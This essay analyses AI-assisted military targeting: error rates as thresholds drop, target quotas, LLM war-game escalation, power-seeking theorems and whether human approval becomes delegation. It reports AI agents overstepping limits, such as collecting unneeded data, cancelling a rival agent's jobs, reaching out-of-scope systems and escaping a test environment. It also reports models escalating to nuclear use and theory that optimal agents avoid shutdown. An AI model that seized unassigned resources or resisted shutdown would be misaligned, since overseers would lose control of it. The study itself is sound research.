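Suppose that at a cut-off of 90 the model picks out 40 per cent of the fighters and one civilian in a thousand. At 80 it picks out 60 per cent of the fighters and five civilians in a thousand, and at 70 it picks out 75 per cent of the fighters and twenty civilians in a thousand.

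| Cut-off | Fighters nominated | Civilians nominated | All nominations | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 800 | 98 | 898 | 11% |
| 80 | 1,200 | 490 | 1,690 | 29% |
| 70 | 1,500 | 1,960 | 3,460 | 57% |

The share of nominations that are wrong is the number of civilians nominated divided by all nominations. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 70 nearly quadruples the list and turns it from mostly right to mostly wrong, even though the model still leaves out 98 per cent of civilians. This happens because civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to one, much as other vehicles outnumbered launchers in the example of 10,000 vehicles.

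The names added each time the cut-off is lowered include a higher share of civilians than the list as a whole. Lowering it from 90 to 80 adds 792 names, half of them civilians. The next reduction adds 1,770 names, 83 per cent of them civilians. An officer told to find a few hundred more targets by the evening would be drawing from these additions, so the error rate of the whole list would understate the chance that each new target is a civilian.

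These rates are invented, but the pattern holds as long as people with lower scores are less likely to be fighters, which is what the score is meant to indicate. Each time the threshold drops, the people added are less likely to be fighters than those already on the list.

A sample's accuracy at one cut-off is therefore weak evidence of accuracy at another. If the staff had audited the list at a cut-off of 90 and found it about 90 per cent accurate, that figure would no longer hold once someone lowered the cut-off to 80. It is unclear which cut-off the Israeli sample used, or whether anyone repeated the check after the cut-off changed.

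A looser definition of who counts as a fighter can hide mistakes. Suppose 300 of the 490 civilians nominated at 80 are police officers, and the staff decides to count police as members of the armed group. The list stays the same, but only 190 of its 1,690 entries now count as mistakes, so the recorded error rate falls from 29 per cent back to 11. The stated goal remains "find the enemy's fighters" throughout.

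### When the number of targets becomes the aim

An army attacks targets to weaken an enemy. It can count the targets every day, but it cannot measure daily how much weaker the enemy has become. If superiors judge a unit by the number of targets, its members have reason to do whatever raises that number, and they may still believe they are weakening the enemy. Social scientists call this general problem Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people start to aim at it.

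Suppose an analyst works a ten-hour day. Researching an enemy headquarters takes the whole day, and destroying it would be worth 50 points to the commander. Researching a junior fighter's home takes 15 minutes, and destroying it would be worth one point. In a day, the analyst can therefore produce either one target worth 50 points or 40 targets worth 40 points in total. The commander should prefer the headquarters, but a unit that reports targets per day will prefer the homes, which yield 40 times as many. Subtracting points for harm to the families inside the homes would widen the gap in value.

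Several accounts from Israel fit this pattern. A member of the targeting directorate told +972 Magazine that staff were "judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". Five officers told the Times that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. One source in the Lavender article called the junior fighters "garbage targets" because they mattered little to the fighting. The scale was part of the original vision. Arab News' *How Israel’s use of AI in Gaza has transformed warfare* quotes Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, writing in 2021 of 80,000 targets prepared before a war and 1,500 new ones every day during it.

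The same investigations suggest that the army counted the harm from its strikes much less carefully than it counted targets. Eleven officers told the Times that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even in reviews after the strikes. A commander could therefore know the exact number of targets but have only a model's estimate of the harm. Annett and Giordano (2026) argue more generally in *Losing the Loop* that military AI tends to favour what staff can measure, and that when the data behind a decision are also used to assess its effects, a force may infer its success without observing it.

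The target count may instead have served a goal that Israel's leaders already had. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) repeats an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that 1,500 targets had been struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets, and Netanyahu said he didn't care about targets and wanted buildings brought down. Ben Daniel, who regards the campaign as genocide, argues that the leadership intended destruction on this scale from the start, and that AI supplied enough separate, approvable targets to carry it out. Israel rejects the accusation of genocide and says it attacks only military targets.

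If Ben Daniel is right, the pressure for numbers served an aim that people had already chosen. The junior officers' accounts suggest instead that meeting the number became an aim in itself among lower ranks. The testimony about daily quotas fits both explanations, and the software did not choose the aim in either. Only evidence about what the leaders intended could show which explanation is right.

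Judging progress by counts also caused trouble long before AI, as American commanders found with body counts in Vietnam. The software reduces the work needed to nominate another target. An analyst who needs ten hours for each target can raise the count only a little, but a staff with a scored list of a whole population can raise it by lowering the cutoff score. The supply of bombs remained a limit. An officer called E. told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped mainly to save munitions.

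Neither the reports on Lavender nor those on the Gospel describe training on accepted nominations, which could build the count into the model itself.

### Whether people still set the criteria

Defenders of these systems can fairly reply that people made every large choice. The army decided that junior members of Hamas were worth killing at home, how many civilians it would accept killing alongside them, and where to put the cut-off. People also came up with the closest thing to a new end, the category of "power targets", which includes residential towers and public buildings. The IDF said that 1,329 of the 2,687 targets it bombed in the first five days were in this category. +972 Magazine's sources said the purpose was to shock civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, and one recalled being asked to find high-rises with "half a floor" that analysts could link to the group. The air force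 said that every attack had a legitimate military target. Whichever account is right, officers had defined the category years before.

Legal scholars usually make a similar assumption about autonomous weapons. As Sari (2026) describes it in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the weapons only match what their sensors detect against a profile that people have supplied, and do not define their own target sets. He also stresses that selecting a target is never a single act, because people and machines apply new criteria at each stage of the targeting cycle.

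That description supports the defence but also shows its weakness, because criteria can change at any of the stages. When a person moves a threshold, for example, the machine has not generated a goal, but that person may be far too junior to set policy. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had dropped. In retrospect he thought this was a serious decision, and he said that senior officers did not make such decisions.

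People also chose the training data. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not regard as militants. The model would then give high scores to anyone else who communicated like a civil servant in that ministry, and officers reviewing the list would see only the scores.

The learned features are the only part of the process that no person chose. In Sariel's book on such machines, people pick the first features and the machine later identifies others by itself. The legal test is whether someone belongs to an armed group or is taking a direct part in hostilities, but the model measures how closely a person resembles the people on a list. The two agree only to the extent that the features are good evidence, and +972 Magazine's sources listed cases where they were not: relatives of militants,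 people who shared a name and nickname with one, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned. In effect, the score could count a second-hand phone towards making someone a target, though no officer had decided that it should.

Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithm develops these criteria itself and that nobody can properly scrutinise them. That may be too strong, since the Washington Post reports that an analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction. Senior commanders had less information, because their reports did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander in that position could not have approved or rejected the criteria, whatever the formal procedure was.

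On the public evidence, Lavender derived criteria that no person gave it, but there is no sign that it set an end. This is goal generation only in a weak and common sense. A spam filter also derives which words are suspicious without being given a list. Lavender's consequences were different because of how the army used its output.

It also means that the third premise doesn't depend on the second. Lavender, as its users describe it, is barely an agent, since it only scores people. The pressure for more targets still changed who counted as a target, through a threshold, a definition and a set of learned features. A military that refused to buy agents would still have this problem.

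### Language models in war games

Lavender offers no evidence about the fourth and fifth steps, where the software would have to interpret a commander's intent or choose between ends. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which language models play national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five language models of the period, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, by having each control eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from sending a message to launching a full nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The simulations opened with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms, though nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent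 was a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, and it would not be sensible to use such a model in a headquarters.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts, which this experiment had not done. They had 214 national security experts play a game about a crisis between the United States and China, then had language models play the same teams. The overall pattern of choices was similar, but the models differed from the experts on individual actions. Under the same strategic guidance, the level of violence a model treated as appropriate depended partly on which model it was. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

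The models in both experiments are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used three much stronger models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers in a crisis. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's action, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, but all-out nuclear attack was rare. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available, which ranged from a minor one to surrender.

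Better models had not become more peaceful, at least in this game. It is less clear whether they had generated goals. Payne gave them the aim of prevailing in the crisis, and using a nuclear weapon was a means to it. The refusal to concede looks more like a criterion that the models supplied, since the rules allowed concessions and a human leader might well have made some. But the models had no population to lose and no reason outside the game to stop, and a human player with nothing at stake might also gamble.

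GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end and much more aggressive when it knew which turn would be the last, although its aim was the same in both. A deadline was enough to change how much force the model treated as acceptable, and an officer might add one to an order without much thought.

None of these games asked a model to nominate individual targets, and a model playing a president has far more freedom than one working within a commander's guidance. The games are therefore better evidence about the fourth step than the fifth. If a commander told a planning agent to keep the port open by Friday without saying how much destruction that was worth, the agent would have to decide. The games suggest that its decision could depend on which company's model the staff was using.

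## Resource seeking: assigned sensors and data versus a drive for more

The fourth premise is that systems that propose targets come to seek more resources than anyone allotted them. A planning agent told to keep a port open would do the job better with another drone, whichever company's model it ran on. "Seeking" could range from filling in a request form to taking over another unit's aircraft, and only some of these behaviours are alarming.

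### Using, asking and taking

Software can use the resources people have given it, request more through an authorised channel, or acquire more without permission. The table applies this distinction to five resources that could help a system nominate targets.

| Resource | Using what it has | Asking for more | Taking more without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor time | Searches video from drones assigned to the missile hunt | Asks the officer who assigns drones for another pass | Redirects a drone that another unit is using |
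| Data | Queries databases that the staff opened for this task | Asks a database's owner for access | Reads unrelated records because its account happens to allow it |
| Computing power | Runs within its quota | Asks an administrator for a larger quota | Starts jobs on another office's machines |
| Munitions | Plans around the missiles set aside for the mission | Recommends moving missiles from another unit | Reserves them in the supply system by itself |
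| Continued operation | Works until its scheduled stop | Warns that stopping now would lose track of the launcher | Prevents or evades the stop |

*Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) distinguishes two senses of "permission". Technical permission means the system won't block an action, while assignment means somebody gave the agent that work to do. Organisations usually grant access by role and rarely change it, but assignments can change every hour, so most accounts can do more than their current task requires. An engineer who restarts another team's service without being asked has done something wrong, even if the system allowed it. By the same standard, an agent that redirects a drone nobody assigned to it has taken that drone without authorisation, whether or not its account allowed the command.

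A dishonest request is harder to classify. In one of Kanchi's simulations, an agent can act within its authority and still win a shared slot by overstating how serious its own incident is. Similarly, a targeting agent that reported a truck it was unsure about as a confirmed launcher would go through the proper channel and get a drone that an officer who knew the truth would have refused.

Systems can also gain resources without seeking them, because people want them to have more. CSET says access to data is the main obstacle to wider military use of decision-support software. Much of the data sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, and CSET wants officials to make it available to the software. It also suggests using such software to plan ammunition resupply and the daily tasking of aircraft, which now follows a 72-hour timeline. If the same system also nominated targets and helped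 distribute the means of striking them, it would have much more influence over munitions than a targeting tool has today, and people would have authorised every step.

### What another look is worth

Branches, shadow or an awkward camera angle can make a model mistake a timber lorry in a photograph for a launcher. Radar images have different weaknesses, so agreement between a photograph and a radar image is better evidence than either alone. Further passes also keep the vehicle's position up to date. Better nominations therefore require more sensing, and more computing power to search the results. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

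Decision theory offers a way to put a value on another look. As Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, explains, the value of information is the expected value of the best decision made with it, minus the expected value of the best decision made without it:

VOI = Σₛ P(s) × maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a)]

- **s** is something the sensor might report, and **P(s)** is the chance of that report.
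- **a** is an action, here striking or holding fire, and **U(a)** is how good its result would be.
- **E[U(a) | s]** is the expected value of the action after report s, and **maxₐ** picks the action with the highest expected value.

Suppose the staff thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the truck on the forest road is a launcher. The commander values destroying a launcher at 100 points, hitting a timber lorry and its driver at −200, and holding fire at zero. Striking now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20, so holding fire is the better choice.

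A nearby drone has a better camera. It would confirm a real launcher 90 per cent of the time and mistake a lorry for a launcher 10 per cent of the time.

| | Drone reports a launcher | Drone reports a lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this report | 58% | 42% |
| Chance that the truck is a launcher | 93% | 14% |
| Expected value of striking | 79 | −157 |
| Best decision | Strike | Hold fire |

The expected value with the drone is 0.58 × 79 + 0.42 × 0, or about 46 points. Without it, the expected value is zero, so the drone's look adds about 46 points.

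But the drone is watching the road ahead of another unit's supply convoy. If moving it adds a 10 per cent chance of an ambush that would lose the force 600 points, the expected loss is 60 points, and the force as a whole ends up 14 points worse off. If the added risk is only 5 per cent, the expected loss is 30 and the force ends up 16 points better off. The officer who assigns drones is responsible for this comparison, and needs to know about both the truck and the convoy.

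A system scored only on accepted nominations would have a reason to move the drone in both cases, including the one where the move leaves the force worse off. Moving the drone gives the system a 58 per cent chance of another accepted nomination, however dangerous the convoy's road is.

Information also has no value in this formula if it wouldn't change the decision. If the staff had started 95 per cent sure that the truck was a launcher, striking would remain the better choice on these numbers even after the drone reported a lorry, so the drone's look would have no value. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target would still apply, which is one reason not to rely on such a calculation alone.

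### Instrumental convergence

The drone is useful because of a particular goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed much more broadly that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", or tendencies that persist unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His examples include drives to protect themselves and to acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Bostrom turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would help them achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His candidates are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

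Bostrom finds the word "drive" unhelpful because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble, and nobody would say they have a drive to do it. An agent could likewise redirect a drone just because its calculations ranked that action highest, without anything like greed.

An agent with a limited goal can still have a reason to seek resources without limit. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to keep checking the count, for as long as checking had no downside and no other action had a higher expected value. The same reasoning applies to targeting software. If the drone in the example keeps reporting a launcher and its errors are independent, the probability that the launcher is there rises from 60 per cent to 93 after one pass, 99.2 after two and 99.9 after three. An agent instructed to be as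 certain as possible, with no penalty for using drone time, would have a reason to request a fourth pass.

The thesis therefore depends heavily on how much an agent must give up to gain resources. Bostrom accepts that agents may not find it worthwhile to acquire more when they must give up a lot to do so or when they face rivals of similar power.

### What Turner and colleagues proved

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, formalized part of this idea. They use a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states, actions that move between them, and a reward for being in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. A discount rate, γ, sets how much future rewards count, and a γ close to 1 means a long horizon.

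They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state s. R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent can't affect it. E is the average over many possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

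If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a system that is off for good stays in one state and has an expected reward of 1/2. The expected reward rises to 2/3 for a system that can choose the better of two states and remain there, and to 3/4 for one that can choose among three. In this sense, a system with more options has more power, whatever the options are.

The proofs don't require rewards to be random in this way. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values to the states. Suppose a system gets 3 points for being off, 1 for watching the depot and 0 for watching the road, and must settle permanently in one state. Of the six ways to assign those values, two give the 3 points to being off. In the other four, the system does better by staying on.

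They prove that, when the environment has certain symmetries, at least as many of these reassignments favour keeping options open as oppose it. They also show that optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown for agents that care only about long-run average reward, because being off is a single state while being on can lead to many.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" conjectures, but does not prove, that optimal policies with a long horizon would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. It also warns that its results apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and rarely see everything. An action that leads to greater power is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, such an action is optimal for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions.

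Turner and Tadepalli's sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the requirement that agents be optimal. Its result applies to any decision procedure that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as its goal. That covers many more systems, but the result is still about tendencies across many possible settings, and a military would deploy a system with only one.

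### Which conditions a targeting agent meets

The argument that a targeting system would seek more resources depends mainly on the system having a long time horizon, an environment where it can gain resources, and a reward that grows with them.

An image classifier has practically no time horizon, because nothing it does with one picture affects what it can do with the next. An agent that keeps plans and memory for weeks comes closer to having one, but how developers score it matters more than how long it runs. If they score each nomination separately, being switched off afterwards doesn't lower the agent's score, but if they score the total for a month, every hour offline does.

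The environment is more open than the one in the theorems, since an enemy hides its launchers and no list of possible states is complete. In practice, the risk depends on whether the agent can take any action that would gain it a resource. Software that reads a database and writes to a screen can't redirect a drone, although it might persuade an officer to do so. Maven now includes Agent Studio, which according to CSIS gives users assistants equipped with their organisation's information and tools. The risk from these assistants depends on which tools they have. The public descriptions of Agent Network mention scanning and presenting options but not assigning sensors.

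Whether the reward grows with resources depends on what the developers score. More sensor time produces more nominations, so a system scored on the number of nominations would always benefit from it. A system scored on accepted nominations would stop benefiting once all the reviewers were busy. A system scored on certainty would keep benefiting, but less with each extra sensor pass.

A targeting agent would meet all three conditions if it were scored over a month, controlled sensors and faced no penalty for using them. Developers could avoid each condition without making the software useless.

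The calculation about the truck and the convoy shows the incentive directly, so the theorems are not really necessary for this conclusion. They are meant for cases in which nobody knows an agent's goal, but people know roughly what targeting software is for and that drones would help. The calculation doesn't show that a real system would act on the incentive.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

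The philosophical criticism mainly targets that gap. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Similarly, an agent whose only goal was to fetch some milk quickly would be foolish to gather resources first. Dynamic targeting is often similar, since a system with ten minutes to find a truck could lose it while trying to obtain another sensor.

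Gallow models an agent with randomly selected desires and finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. The model does show biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards those that allow more choices later. Either bias could favour taking the drone in a particular case.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that agents usually have more than one goal. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The equivalent for a targeting agent would be training it to give real weight to other units' needs and to the limits of its assignment.

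He also argues that counting options is a poor way to predict behaviour. Suppose designers replaced the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where an agent could only count sheep and could never leave. Dreamland would contain more options than the outside world, so by the logic of the theorems most agents would go there. Either this is an easy solution to the danger, or a sensible agent would see that Dreamland is much the same as being off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to whether an agent would resist shutdown.

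This is a good objection to predicting behaviour from the theorems alone. It is weaker against the drone example, which doesn't depend on counting states and involves a resource that plainly serves the system's goal.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the thesis against Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad. He defines power as the ability to bring about a larger set of possible results, and proves that agents with randomly generated goals are more likely to choose greater power in several precise senses. But he proves that many choices can't be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goal.

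His proof uses a choice between two options, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. If only one outcome is bad for the agent, it should choose the first option, which guarantees a good result. If only one outcome is good, it should choose the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of that outcome instead of 1/3. In targeting, software designed above all never to propose a school might need better records of civilian buildings, while software designed to find a single launcher might need the drone.

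Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts much more about agents that could gain nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal, than about agents in a world with many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and uses up resources. A headquarters full of officers, administrators and rival units is much closer to the second case.

He also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If a group of friends would all accept whatever pizza any one of them suggested, each has complete power over the order. Drone time is different, because a drone over the forest can't also watch the convoy's road.

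### What tested agents have taken

Experiments provide better evidence than theorems about whether current agents take things nobody assigned them, though none of the experiments below involved targeting. In *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), ten agents worked through 1,182 invented tasks in fields such as health care and finance. Each task could be completed with only a limited set of data. In one example, an agent that needed a single vital sign also retrieved the patient's national ID number and home address.

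All ten agents collected sensitive data they didn't need, in between 7 and 52 per cent of cases. Agents that completed more tasks generally collected more. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 and collected too much in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for Claude, so an agent can be competent without collecting as much unneeded data. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Some of this behaviour may also reflect carelessness more than a drive for data, because requesting every field in a record is simpler than working out which ones are necessary. The same habit in a targeting agent could fill a depot's target folder with private information about everyone who lives nearby.

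The researchers also cite earlier work showing that a model's answers to questions about privacy don't reliably predict what it does as an agent. That weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give people tumours to speed up cancer research, and took its refusal as a sign that language models understand moral limits. Models may well understand these limits, but an answer in conversation doesn't show how a model would act with tools and a deadline.

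Kanchi's experiments are closer to the case of the other unit's drone. Two agents running on the same model each had to prepare a software release on shared machines. Either could cancel the other's jobs, although written instructions assigned each agent only its own jobs. Kanchi varied whether the agents competed for reward, whether a list of possible actions included interfering with the other agent's work, and whether the instructions stated what interfering would achieve. Kanchi ran each combination 52 times on each of three models.

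| Agents competing, with interference... | GLM-5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not listed as an option | 0 of 52 | 0 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| Listed, payoff not stated | 6 of 52 | 3 of 52 | 20 of 52 |
| Listed, payoff stated | 18 of 52 | 48 of 52 | 52 of 52 |

The agents responded strongly to an incentive, as the instrumental argument would suggest, but they never looked for the opportunity themselves, even though they had the necessary tool throughout. A targeting interface that listed every drone in the area beside the expected gain from redirecting it might therefore cause a problem that a plainer interface would not.

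Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered with the other agent's work in 100 runs of a test in which older models interfered about nine times in ten. The reason they gave was mostly the harm to the other agent, not that the work belonged to someone else. The result is encouraging, but an agent that reasons this way might still borrow a drone it believed to be idle.

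These are one independent researcher's simulations, and in the software task the interference mainly set a rival back. In a second simulation, agents handling security incidents competed for a shared slot, which is more like competing for a sensor. In 43 of the 44 cases of interference in that simulation, the other agent's incident was blocking the interfering agent from the slot.

Some agents have gone much further outside their limits. Kanchi recounts two disclosures from July 2026. Anthropic reported that Claude models in cybersecurity evaluations had reached real systems they had been told were out of reach, and had compromised three outside organisations. It said the models acted "under the false belief that all accessible entities were intended to be in-scope". OpenAI reported that its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a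 platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic's explanation points to a misunderstanding about which systems were part of the test, and clearer instructions might have prevented it. An agent that entered a system for its information, knowing the system was off limits, would be a more obvious case of resource seeking.

Both cases arose in cybersecurity tests, where the task is to break into systems, so they provide little evidence about how often an agent doing staff work would behave this way. But they do show that current agents can, outside a simulation, gain access nobody meant them to have.

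Giving an agent more access than it needs is dangerous even when the agent has no tendency to misuse it. Kanchi describes an agent in the Cline software project whose only task was to sort reported problems. It shared credentials with the system for publishing releases, and outsiders who compromised it caused an unauthorised release of a package affecting a tool with millions of users. An enemy that gained control of a targeting agent would likewise gain access to everything the agent's account could reach.

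### The drone that did not attack its operator

The best-known story about a military AI turning on the people who limit it is not evidence that this has happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described what sounded like a simulated test. In the story, according to PolitiFact, an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a person giving the final instruction. Its training had reinforced destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator for refusing permission.

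Hamilton later said he had misspoken. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the society's correction, which calls the story a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. According to The War Zone, Hamilton also told the society that the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". Verdict reports that an Air Force spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, separately denied that the service had run any such simulation.

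Hamilton still considered the outcome plausible, and as a thought experiment the story illustrates a real problem with rewards. If a drone gets a point for each site it destroys and nothing for obeying a refusal, every refusal deprives it of a point, and authority to fire becomes one more resource it lacks. Giving it a point for obeying would remove that reason to act against the operator, but might encourage it to propose sites the operator was sure to refuse. Either way, the result follows from the rewards the storyteller chose, and nobody observed a drone behaving this way.

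No public evidence shows a fielded targeting system taking sensors, data, computing power, munitions or authority that nobody had assigned to it. CSIS's detailed account of Maven describes people assigning tasks and ordering strikes through the platform, and reports no such incident. This is only moderately reassuring, because armed forces disclose little about how these systems behave. They might also miss such an incident themselves if they relied on an ordinary access log. If an agent's account allowed it to redirect a drone assigned to someone else, the log would record a valid command, and an investigator would have to compare it with that hour's assignments to find the problem.

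## When approval becomes delegation

Software can gain authority without acting to obtain it. If the people who approve targets stop judging them, the software's proposals determine what the force attacks, even though every approval is formally in order. Delegation here means that a decision has been transferred in practice, whether or not a person still approves the result. Detecting it requires finding out who settles the outcome, and a signature is weak evidence of that.

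### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends largely on who has the information. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate choose among projects that look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and some of the projects would be disastrous. A superior who has studied them picks the best one, but one who hasn't accepts the subordinate's proposal if their interests are close enough, because picking at random would be too risky.

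If the superior is informed with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, the share of cases that the subordinate settles is:

(1 − E) × e

Suppose a commander knows enough to judge 10 per cent of cases independently, and the software has a proposal ready in 95 per cent. The software's proposal then settles 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86 per cent, of cases, although the commander signs every approval and could overrule any of them. If the commander had time to study half the cases, the figure would fall to about 48 per cent.

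Approving without checking is rational in this model. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that give subordinates more real authority, and a headquarters with a long list of fleeting targets has both. They also saw a benefit in giving subordinates more influence, which gives them more reason to investigate, but this doesn't apply to software, which searches just as thoroughly however much influence it has.

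When a commander approves a target without studying it, the decision has passed to the software only if nobody else in the chain knew enough to refuse.

### Deciding by writing the list

Whoever controls the options can determine the final choice without making it. Suppose a commander who had studied the whole missile force would rank five sites in this order: command post, fuel store, depot, railway bridge, repair workshop. The screen shows only three. The commander picks the command post if it is shown, but picks the fuel store if the three are the fuel store, the bridge and the workshop. If the depot replaces the fuel store, the commander picks the depot.

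Whoever writes a list of three sites can therefore get the commander to choose any site except the two the commander likes least. The commander chooses freely each time, and nothing on the screen is false. Software that ranks sites by a slightly different measure of importance from the commander's would have the same effect, even if nobody intended it.

The commander can reject all three or ask for more, which limits this power. But people usually ask for more only if they suspect something is missing.

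### Five tests, and how each can mislead

Nobody can observe real authority directly. An armed force could, however, measure five things that bear on it.

| What to measure | What would suggest delegation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per review | Reviewers spend seconds on cases that need research | A timber lorry in a clear image takes seconds to reject, and a folder can stay open for an hour while nobody reads it |
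| Rejection rate | Reviewers accept nearly everything | The nominations may be good |
| Independent evidence | Reviewers see only what the software supplies | Two sources may share one origin, and reviewers may never open the sources they can reach |
| Sight of what the software left out | Reviewers can't see the candidates it dropped | Nobody may have time to read hundreds of omissions, and the list can't include what the software never found |
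| Unaided choice | The approver would have chosen differently without the software | The changed choice may be the better one |

Review time is the easiest sign of delegation to record, but also the easiest to misread. One Israeli officer reported spending 20 seconds on each of Lavender's junior targets. That would be weaker evidence of delegation if someone else had researched the person first, but the officer's account suggests nobody had.

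The rejection rate alone does not measure how well a team checks nominations, because it also depends on how many nominations are wrong. For example, two teams might never reject a good nomination. The careful team receives nominations of which 2 per cent are wrong, and catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The careless team receives nominations of which 16 per cent are wrong, and catches 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Both reject 1.6 per cent of what they receive, but the careful team lets through 4 wrong targets per thousand nominations and the careless team lets through 144.

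A commander could tell the two teams apart by planting nominations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons.

Asking what the approver would have chosen unaided comes closest to the definition of delegation. Nobody can answer that for a single case, but researchers can answer it for groups by comparing people who have an AI's advice with people who don't. In a 2020 experiment reported in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Nobody in the unaided group chose person C. In the group told that an AI had picked C, 35 per cent chose C, making it the most common answer. Those who did said they trusted AI, and several wrote that it didn't make mistakes.

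In that experiment the software's influence was plainly bad. But software can also change a decision for the better, as when a commander who would have bombed a school holds back because the software found the playground. The measure detects influence in both cases, and only a separate check of accuracy can show whether it did harm.

### What volume does to errors

A hypothetical team has 2,000 minutes of reviewing time a day, roughly four people's shifts. One nomination in ten is wrong. Reviewers catch 90 per cent of the wrong ones when they spend 20 minutes on each nomination, 60 per cent when they spend five minutes, and 30 per cent when they spend two. They never reject a good nomination. The number of wrong targets they approve is the number of nominations multiplied by the share that are wrong and by the share of those that reviewers miss.

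| Nominations a day | Minutes for each | Wrong nominations | Caught | Approved in error | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9% |
| 400 | 5 | 40 | 24 | 16 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 3% |

Ten times as many nominations lead to 70 times as many wrong approvals. A factor of ten comes from volume and a factor of seven from haste, because reviewers now miss 70 per cent of the errors instead of 10 per cent. The rejection rate has dropped by two-thirds, so a manager who watched only that number might conclude that the software had improved.

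More strikes may also achieve more, so for some purposes the share of approved targets that are wrong is a fairer measure. That share rises from 1.1 per cent to 7.2 per cent. To bring it back to 1.1 per cent at a thousand nominations a day, the software would have to cut its share of wrong nominations from 10 per cent to about 1.6 per cent. Such an improvement is possible, and would be a good reason to accept shorter reviews if someone had measured it.

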